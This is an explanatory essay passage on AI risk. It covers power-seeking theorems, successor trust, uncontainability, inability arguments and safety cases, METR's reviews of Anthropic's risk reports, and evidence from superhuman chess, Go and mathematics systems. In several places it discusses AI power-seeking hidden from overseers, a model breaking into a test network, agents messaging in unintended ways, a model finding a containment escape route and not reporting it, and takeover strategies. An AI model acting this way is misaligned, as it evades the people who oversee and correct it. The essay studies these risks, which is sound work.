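Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't infer much about how a particular agent will behave from a fact about most possible goals. An AI gets its goals from training, which doesn't pick them at random. This may be the most important objection, but training could also make power-seeking more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which the language models trained to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that punishing visible power-seeking could teach an AI to seek power discreetly.

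Turner was already cautious about an early version of the results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a note from that time, he called one of the connections he had proved "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. He still thought there was a good chance that a fully general theorem existed.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a more general result. He assumes an agent that always chooses whatever gives it the best expected outcome, but assumes nothing about what it values. He defines power as the range of outcomes, with their probabilities, that an agent can bring about. On this definition, survival gives an agent at least as much power as death, because a living agent can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information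 can't reduce its power either, since the agent can always ignore it.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

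| Agent's goal | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The hard-to-please agent wants its one good outcome, while the easy-to-please one wants to avoid its one bad outcome. Someone who doesn't know which agent they are dealing with can't tell which situation it would prefer.

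Tarsney thinks this problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful to almost any agent, so an agent with that chance may accept considerable sacrifices or risks to gain such power. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do.

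Instrumental convergence is most informative about an AI that has a real chance of taking control. It can't show that an AI will ever get that chance, which depends on the AI's abilities and how much power people have given it. Thorstad's criticism still applies, since an AI that cares about people might turn down even absolute power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe, but he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

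### Trusting a successor

An AI that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites its own code, will face a version of the same problem, because it has to decide whether to go ahead without knowing exactly what the new system will do. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. The older system can't check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It has to reason from the design, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they concluded that their program would try to win.

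Researchers have studied the problem using agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent might try to reason that its successor thinks as it does, and that since its own reasoning is sound, the successor's is too. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this argument. It shows that if a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. A system that could prove that all its own proofs are sound could therefore prove anything, including that 1 equals 0. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

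An agent that trusts its successors without good reason has a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It can leave the job to its successor, which can leave it to the next one, and so on for ever. According to the paper, the partial solutions so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

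Real AI systems don't need a formal proof before they act, so the Löbian obstacle may never stop one from building a successor. But Soares and Fallenstein warn that similar difficulties appear in some systems that reason with probabilities. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses a much stricter design, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving the change was worthwhile. AI companies test new models before releasing them, which is closer to how a hospital appoints a surgeon. The hospital can't foresee every cut the surgeon will make, but it can look at the results of earlier operations. An AI smarter than any before it has no such record on the tasks that only it can do.

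## Whether we can list everything a smarter agent might do

Safety plans for AI usually start by listing the ways a system could cause harm, and then deal with each one. If the AI is smarter than the people who wrote the list, it may do something they left out. By contrast, a hospital can list the operations a new surgeon might perform.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Usually this is because the agent is smarter than we are, which is also the reason for Vingean uncertainty. But Arbital points out that a less capable agent can also be uncontainable if it searches in places where people find it hard to look.

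In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex used a program that imitated natural selection to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The program tried random changes on real hardware and kept whatever worked best. One of the winning circuits was a radio receiver instead of an oscillator. It picked up a signal from nearby computers and passed it on. The program contained no information about radio, but an engineer who had listed every known design for an oscillator would have missed this one.

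### Simple and rich domains

How completely we can list what a smarter agent might do depends on the setting in which it acts. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, and a computer can list them all in moments. Even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, so extra intelligence gives no advantage against such an opponent.

Chess has around $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions. A beginner can use the rules to list every move a champion could make, but the rules don't specify which moves are good. People can still be certain that some things are impossible for any player, however brilliant, such as giving checkmate with only a king.

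In a real chess match, a player who cared only about the recorded result could also bribe the referee, drug the opponent or switch two pieces while nobody was looking. The rules of chess list none of these options. Arbital makes the same point about noughts and crosses. A machine that could turn its transistors into a radio might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. That is fanciful, but Bird and Layzell's circuit could receive radio signals, though it could not transmit them.

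| Domain | Can people list the options? | Can people tell which are best? | What can people rule out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses on paper | Yes, all of them | Yes | Any win against a competent player |
| Chess on paper | Yes, at each turn | Only in some positions | Anything the rules forbid |
| The physical world | No | No | Whatever well-tested laws of nature forbid |

A domain is "rich", relative to human intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for people to find the best strategies and the rules they know don't let them rule out much. Chess meets the first condition but not the second, because its known rules let people rule out a lot. The physical world, which includes every computer, meets both.

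### A drawing of an air conditioner

People may fail to think of a strategy and still recognise it as workable when they see it. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's well-protected test network by a route nobody had planted, a security engineer could presumably read the steps afterwards and see why they worked. Arbital uses "strong cognitive uncontainability" for a harder case, in which the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't expect its strategy to work even if they saw the whole plan in advance.

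Someone a thousand years ago who wanted to cool a house might have suggested building it in the shade or running stream water through the rooms. If a time traveller had given them a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have seen a box of pipes. The machine evaporates a liquid indoors at low pressure, which takes heat from the room, then compresses the vapour so that it condenses outdoors and releases the heat. Many people at the time knew that evaporation cools things, because they kept drinking water in porous jars. But they didn't know that pressure changes a liquid's boiling point, or that electricity could drive a pump, so the drawing would have given them no reason to expect cold air.

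A demonstration would convince people in minutes that an air conditioner works, but a demonstration is a terrible way to learn about a weapon. Strong uncontainability is therefore mainly a problem for reviewing plans in advance, for instance when a committee approves an AI's proposal because no step in it looks dangerous.

It isn't clear whether we are in the same position as the owner of that house. We might be, because people a thousand years ago had the same brains as ours and lacked only knowledge, and there is no special reason to think our generation is the first to know everything that matters. But some of our knowledge does set limits. Chemists can be sure that no chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the person running it, because reactions rearrange electrons and don't change atomic nuclei. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already completely know the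 laws behind everyday life, even if deeper ones remain to be found.

If Carroll is right, the physical world is more like chess than the air conditioner comparison suggests, because people know the basic rules but not most of what follows from them. Nobody can calculate from the laws of physics how an untested protein will affect the body or how a particular listener will react to a sentence. An AI is therefore more likely to surprise people with a fact about cells, software or human psychology than with a new force of nature.

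### Making the domain smaller

People could reason safely about a much smarter agent if they could list everything it can do to the outside world and knew enough about the results to rule out a disaster. They might be able to create these conditions by restricting what the agent can output.

Suppose an AI receives mathematical statements and can respond only with formal proofs. A short, simple program checks each proof, and people see only whether it passed. Twenty statements then allow $2^{20}$ patterns of results, or about a million. By comparison, there are $10^{2000}$ possible 500-word messages using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, though nearly all of them are gibberish. If the checking program is sound, the AI can affect the results only by withholding proofs, because it can't pass off a false statement as proved.

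Having few options isn't enough to make an agent safe. A single yes or no could start a war if someone had connected the answer to a missile launcher, so people also have to know what will happen after each answer. And they have to be sure that the AI can't affect the world in any other way, such as through a bug in the checking program. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, exchanged messages in a way that OpenAI hadn't intended.

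The restrictions also make an AI less useful. Companies want AIs that can write emails, run programs and buy things, and each of these abilities adds more possible actions than anyone can list. An AI that only proves theorems might still be useful, but it wouldn't stop another company from building one without these restrictions.

### Does the idea excuse any claim?

Appeals to uncontainability can seem impossible to refute with evidence. If a critic shows that a plan for taking over the world would fail, a believer can answer that a smarter mind would find a better one.

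This is a fair complaint about how some people use the idea. A list may be incomplete, but that is not evidence that any particular item belongs on it. Someone who claims that a superintelligence could kill everyone in a day needs evidence about how quickly things can kill people, and the air conditioner example doesn't include any. Unknown facts can also be obstacles. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and their plans could never work because of facts about matter that they didn't know.

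A more modest claim is that lists made in advance tend to leave out things that later happen, and people can test that. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a useful estimate for this kind of problem. If a company has recorded $N$ incidents, and $N_1$ of them are of a kind it has seen exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

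Suppose a company has recorded 400 incidents, and 20 of them are of kinds it has seen only once. It should then expect about one in twenty of its next incidents to be of a kind it hasn't seen before. If that fraction kept falling, that would be evidence that the company's list of kinds was nearly complete for that system. But the estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same source as past ones, so the company can't rely on it just after training a much more capable model, when it would be most useful.

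### Inability arguments

Lists of pathways matter in practice because AI companies use them to argue that their models are safe. An inability argument has roughly this form:

1. These are the pathways by which an AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Each pathway requires certain abilities.
3. Tests show that this model lacks at least one ability that each pathway requires.
4. So the risk of a catastrophe from this model is low.

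This argument is attractive because it holds whatever the model's goals are. If a model couldn't do serious harm, nobody has to find out whether it is hostile.

For a weak system, the argument is sound even if the list is incomplete. A program that loses track of every task after ten minutes can't carry out a plot that takes a month, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Weak systems can still do something unexpected, as the radio circuit did, but they can't combine enough unexpected steps to threaten a civilisation. The main exception is a weak system, such as the Soviet warning system of 1983, that people have connected to something dangerous.

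As models improve, they stop failing at tasks that almost every pathway requires, and the argument has to rely on narrower gaps. For instance, a model might be able to plan for a month but lack the knowledge to grow a virus. This gap blocks only the pathways that involve growing a virus, so it matters much more whether the list of pathways is complete. RAND's search for ways an AI could cause extinction had the same limitation, because it covered only three kinds of danger.

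The total risk can't exceed the sum of two parts:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le P(\text{listed pathways}) + P(\text{unlisted pathways})$$

Suppose a company has listed ten pathways and shown that each has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they contribute at most 0.1%. If unlisted pathways contribute another 1%, eliminating every danger on the list would only lower the total risk from at most 1.1% to 1%. Testing the model for abilities on the list doesn't reduce that remaining 1%.

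Companies know their lists have gaps. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a 2023 draft, included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, or "unknown unknowns". Such a search is worthwhile, but people can find only the risks they are able to recognise.

The third step of the argument is also getting weaker, because testers are running out of tests that the models fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's new model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model could find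 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked this ability, so it had to rely on safeguards.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. The summary adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had "saturated", meaning the models did too well for the tests to measure further progress.

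Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on what the models can't do, and also on monitoring and evidence about the models' goals. It begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and later claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is close to saying that the list of pathways is good enough. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

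In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they found the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

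Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if it existed. This is a serious problem because a "low" rating may then be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a company's methods produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating would then reduce the chance that the risk is high from 10% to only about 7%.

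The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a small staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field, indicated that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough.

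So METR twice found the company's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was low, because the models' abilities were limited. That reasoning won't work for a model whose limits testers can't find. In November, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

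### Safety cases

Aviation and nuclear power companies have to write "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. A safety case for an AI model can include an inability argument, as well as evidence about safeguards or the model's goals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

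Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Some of these measures don't depend on a complete list. Cutting off the internet makes the domain smaller by blocking every plan that needs it, including plans nobody has thought of. But the protection lasts only as long as the restriction, and a model that people use for ordinary work needs some access to the world. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, which may reveal escape routes that people would miss. However, a model similar to the one in training might miss the same routes, or find one and not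 report it.

The comparison with aviation is also too generous because a misaligned AI, unlike an aircraft, might look for gaps in its own safety case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk mainly about verifying safety cases. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AIs might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would prefer outside investigators to work more like scientists, proposing possible dangers, looking for evidence of each and publishing as much of it as they can. This would probably make lists of pathways longer and better, though it couldn't show that they were complete.

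### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

People who design encryption have lived with an incomplete list for a long time. Someone trying to guess a 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possibilities to get through. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying them all would take

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{13}\ \text{years}$$

or about 11 trillion years. But this is only the time needed for guessing, and a mathematical shortcut could be far faster. Designers choose methods and key lengths that resist every shortcut they know about. Their confidence that there isn't a better one comes largely from years in which capable people have looked and failed. It is an inability argument about every attacker in the world.

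Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so anyone with the ability could have found them earlier.

Security experts had always known that someone might discover a flaw of this kind, so their lists included the general category, but the specific methods were missing, at least from public lists. This is probably a case of ordinary uncontainability rather than the strong form, since experts can usually check an attack on a code by trying it. Outsiders can't be sure, because the companies are withholding their methods and haven't named the algorithms. It's also unclear from the statement how much of the work the models did.

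OpenAI and Anthropic said their findings weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, to withstand future quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent. Both companies still moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and urged everyone else to hurry too.

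Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, and they say that finding such problems early gives defenders time to act. In this case the defenders also had a replacement ready, based on different mathematics. The argument for trusting the replacement also depends on people having looked for a shortcut without finding one.

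## Evidence from machines that already outperform people

When people look for a shortcut and don't find one, either it doesn't exist or they weren't good enough to find it. Machines that outperform people make it easier to tell which. Programs have beaten the best humans at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since 2016, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. None is a superintelligence, but they let researchers test some claims that Vinge and his critics could only illustrate with analogies to goldfish and ants.

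### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

An AI that tried to defeat humanity would probably start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Chess players can test whether skill makes up for such a disadvantage by playing with "odds", where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

An ordinary chess program plays below its best when giving odds, such as starting without a rook, because it assumes perfect replies. Every move then seems to lose, and the program has little basis for choosing the one most likely to confuse a human. Volunteers have therefore adapted an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, to account for human mistakes. Lichess, the website that hosts the games, compares this to rock paper scissors. Choosing at random is safe against anyone, but paper is better against somebody who always throws rock, even though it would lose to scissors. Similarly, Leela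 avoids exchanging pieces even when this objectively worsens its position. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that at odds, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension.

Komodo Dragon, an earlier program, played three matches against grandmasters without one of its knights, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10, according to Marcogio9 (2024), *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*. Leela does far better. The Leela results below come from the project's own reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from three forum threads, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Most of the figures are from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers.

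| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, a former challenger for the world title | Scored 8.5 out of 9 |
| A knight | A few minutes | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of fast chess | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
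| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong club players and masters | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Lost 20–14 |
| A queen | About a minute | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew the match |
| A queen | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | Levy Rozman, an international master | Lost 3–2 |

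So skill can make up for a large handicap, but not for every one. Nakamura scored 13% when Leela started without a knight, 32% without a rook and 50% without a queen, even though the queen match was the fastest and so the hardest for a human. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Titled players played more than 400 games at the speed in the table, and only Xiong managed it.

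Extra time helps the human a great deal. In a 40-move game, players have about 6.5 seconds a move at the speed the top-50 grandmasters mostly used, compared with 165 seconds in Jerusalem. Leela kept moving quickly in Jerusalem, on as many as twelve boards at once, so only its opponents benefited from the slower pace. It performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. By the Elo formula, this difference of nearly 600 points means that someone evenly matched with Leela in the fast games would be expected to score about 97% against it in the slow ones. The true effect may be smaller, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably hadn't caught up with their strength.

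Even with plenty of time, players had to be very careful to win. The Leela Chess Zero project measured each player's accuracy, or how closely their moves matched those of a strong program. Nobody who started a rook ahead beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy, and some lost with over 90%. People who hold most of the resources can therefore lose them through a series of small errors. An AI at a disadvantage would have a reason to create confusion and force quick decisions, which is why people should want to slow things down.

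Chess is still a weak guide to real-world conflict. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules, and there is no luck, so chess may exaggerate what skill can do where important facts are hidden. The rules also protect Leela when it is the weaker side, because it always gets its next move, however few pieces it has left, and its opponent can't unplug it. On the other hand, the rules stop Leela from taking control of its opponent's pieces, while an AI in the world could try to persuade people to change sides.

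Leela's odds programs had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers improved them along the way, whereas an AI attempting a takeover might have only one try. And the human players couldn't use chess software. Anyone with an extra rook and a free program on a phone would almost certainly beat Leela, so people with weaker AIs might hold off a stronger one, provided that the weaker AIs stayed on their side.

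### The blind spot in Go programs

A machine can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. The best-known example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player loses a group of stones when the opponent fills every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. Its most successful strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a huge group.

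The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but wasn't much good at Go in general. It could still win even when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then retrained their adversary, which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more positions, but another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions a move. The researchers also tried other defences, including a different kind of neural network, and newly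 trained adversaries beat them all. A human player could easily have handled the positions these adversaries created.

This is good news for anyone hoping to stop a more capable AI, but the attackers had advantages that people might not have in a real conflict. They could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never learned from its defeats. Strong players had been playing against superhuman Go programs for years, but the attackers still needed an AI to find the strategy. AI companies have copies of their own models to practise on, but an AI that escaped could go on learning. A strategy that works 56% of the time is also a poor defence if the first failure is a catastrophe.

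Blind spots are also dangerous in themselves. If people rely on AIs to guard networks or watch other AIs, an attacker who finds a weakness in one may get past many, as happened with the Go attack.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The Go attack that people learned from a machine was a simple trick. Learning what makes a superhuman player good is harder. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself.

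AlphaZero can't explain its ideas in words, so the researchers looked for them in its neural network:

1. They compared the network's internal activity on the line of play AlphaZero chose with its activity on worse lines, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate "concept".
2. They kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples.
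3. For each remaining concept, they picked chess positions that illustrated it well.
4. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried a new set.

All four grandmasters did better after studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people knew but "is ultimately not beyond human grasp".

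That is true of the concepts they tested, but the second step had already removed any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn, so the study provides little evidence about the ideas that were hardest to teach. The sample was also tiny, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice with this kind of puzzle. But the wider history of Go supports the same conclusion. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that their decisions improved noticeably after superhuman programs appeared.

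The results count against Vinge's comparison with a goldfish, which would learn nothing from any number of examples. They fit Deutsch's view that people can in principle understand anything another mind can understand, but they don't show that people can catch up with AlphaZero. The grandmasters got better at a few kinds of position, and AlphaZero would still have beaten all of them.

### Checking is easier than finding

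People can sometimes judge work that they couldn't have produced. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives an example. Suppose Facebook's owner asks an employee to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method. But if someone gives the employee a list of 300 names, the employee only has to check 44,850 pairs. Whether such problems are harder to solve than to check is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

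Mathematicians can now check proofs in a similar way. A proof written for the software Lean spells out every step, and a fairly small program accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before. The check doesn't depend on where the proof came from or why anyone thought of it.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. AI did more than search for counterexamples, which made up only a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human work over the past decade.

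On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Lean has checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish it.

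Even with Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of them, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. Comparing the statements takes an expert who understands the question, but it is far less work than following the proof.

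The release also shows that current models are far from all-powerful. OpenAI's model failed on more than nine out of ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. But Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each success used only $100 to $1,000 worth of computing.

### A limit that turned out not to exist

In late October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that had supported results across computer science since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting satisfies all the rules.

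Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. People had found faster methods, but the hypothesis claimed that there was a limit, some constant $c$ greater than zero such that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that with $m$ rules, the new method takes about

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \times 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

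steps, where $O$ hides constant factors. For any $c$, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$, so there is no such limit. It falls very slowly. If the constant in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms natural, the exponent would be about $0.71n$ for a million switches and still $0.36n$ for $10^{100}$ of them. The result is therefore important for what it says is possible, and has little immediate practical use.

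Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. One of the main reasons to trust the hypothesis was that experts had failed to disprove it. Trust in encryption also rests largely on experts' failure to break it, although the new method does not break any code by itself.

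People understood the refutation surprisingly quickly. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, said the first version OpenAI sent was completely unreadable (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). He and two colleagues helped produce a clearer one before the announcement. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, which gave up some of the speed to make the idea easier to follow. Less than a month later, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

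So experts had for 27 years missed a method that they could explain within a few weeks of seeing it. In Arbital's terms, this was ordinary uncontainability, not the strong kind. Other results from 2026 are similar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything "fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suspected that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

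These comments suggest that much of AI's advantage in mathematics comes from wide knowledge, persistence and trying approaches that look unpromising. These abilities are closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to a different kind of mind. But they are also a reason not to dismiss weak superhumanity, since they were enough to overturn assumptions that whole fields relied on.

### Checking without understanding

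A person can know that a proof is correct without knowing why the result is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a difficult proof, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

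The problem is therefore older than AI, but AI produces proofs much faster than people can digest them. OpenAI's AI solved an open problem of Henry Yuen's. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that he presumes the proof is correct because of the Lean version, but will need time to take it in. Another researcher writes in *Even more on AI and math* that he was dissatisfied with a correct solution to a problem he cared about, because the proof gave little intuition and seemed to have "powered through" complications that would have made most human mathematicians look for a simpler way.

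Understanding a result matters because people want to use it for something else. A certificate that a bridge is safe doesn't show whether a longer one would stand, but someone who knows why the design works can tell. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects the 372 solutions to have practical value if and when mathematicians understand the new ideas in them. The alternative, he says, is to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. People could then still check each result, but they would depend on machines to decide which results to look for.

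### When the answer key is wrong

Calculations in physics are harder to check than formal proofs, because someone must first work out the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems from experts who had solved them but not published the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The problems have definite numerical answers that are hard to guess, and the AI agents received no hints.

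OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of the 50 problems. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that the researchers then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its answer was that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts looked again and found subtle errors of their own. Once they had corrected them, Astra had 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. It still got 46 right without internet access. The one problem it missed with access was partly a play on words.

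Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now sends Astra one of his old papers a day, and it returns comments on nearly all of them. Faulty answer keys are apparently common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed 250 answers that standard tests had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

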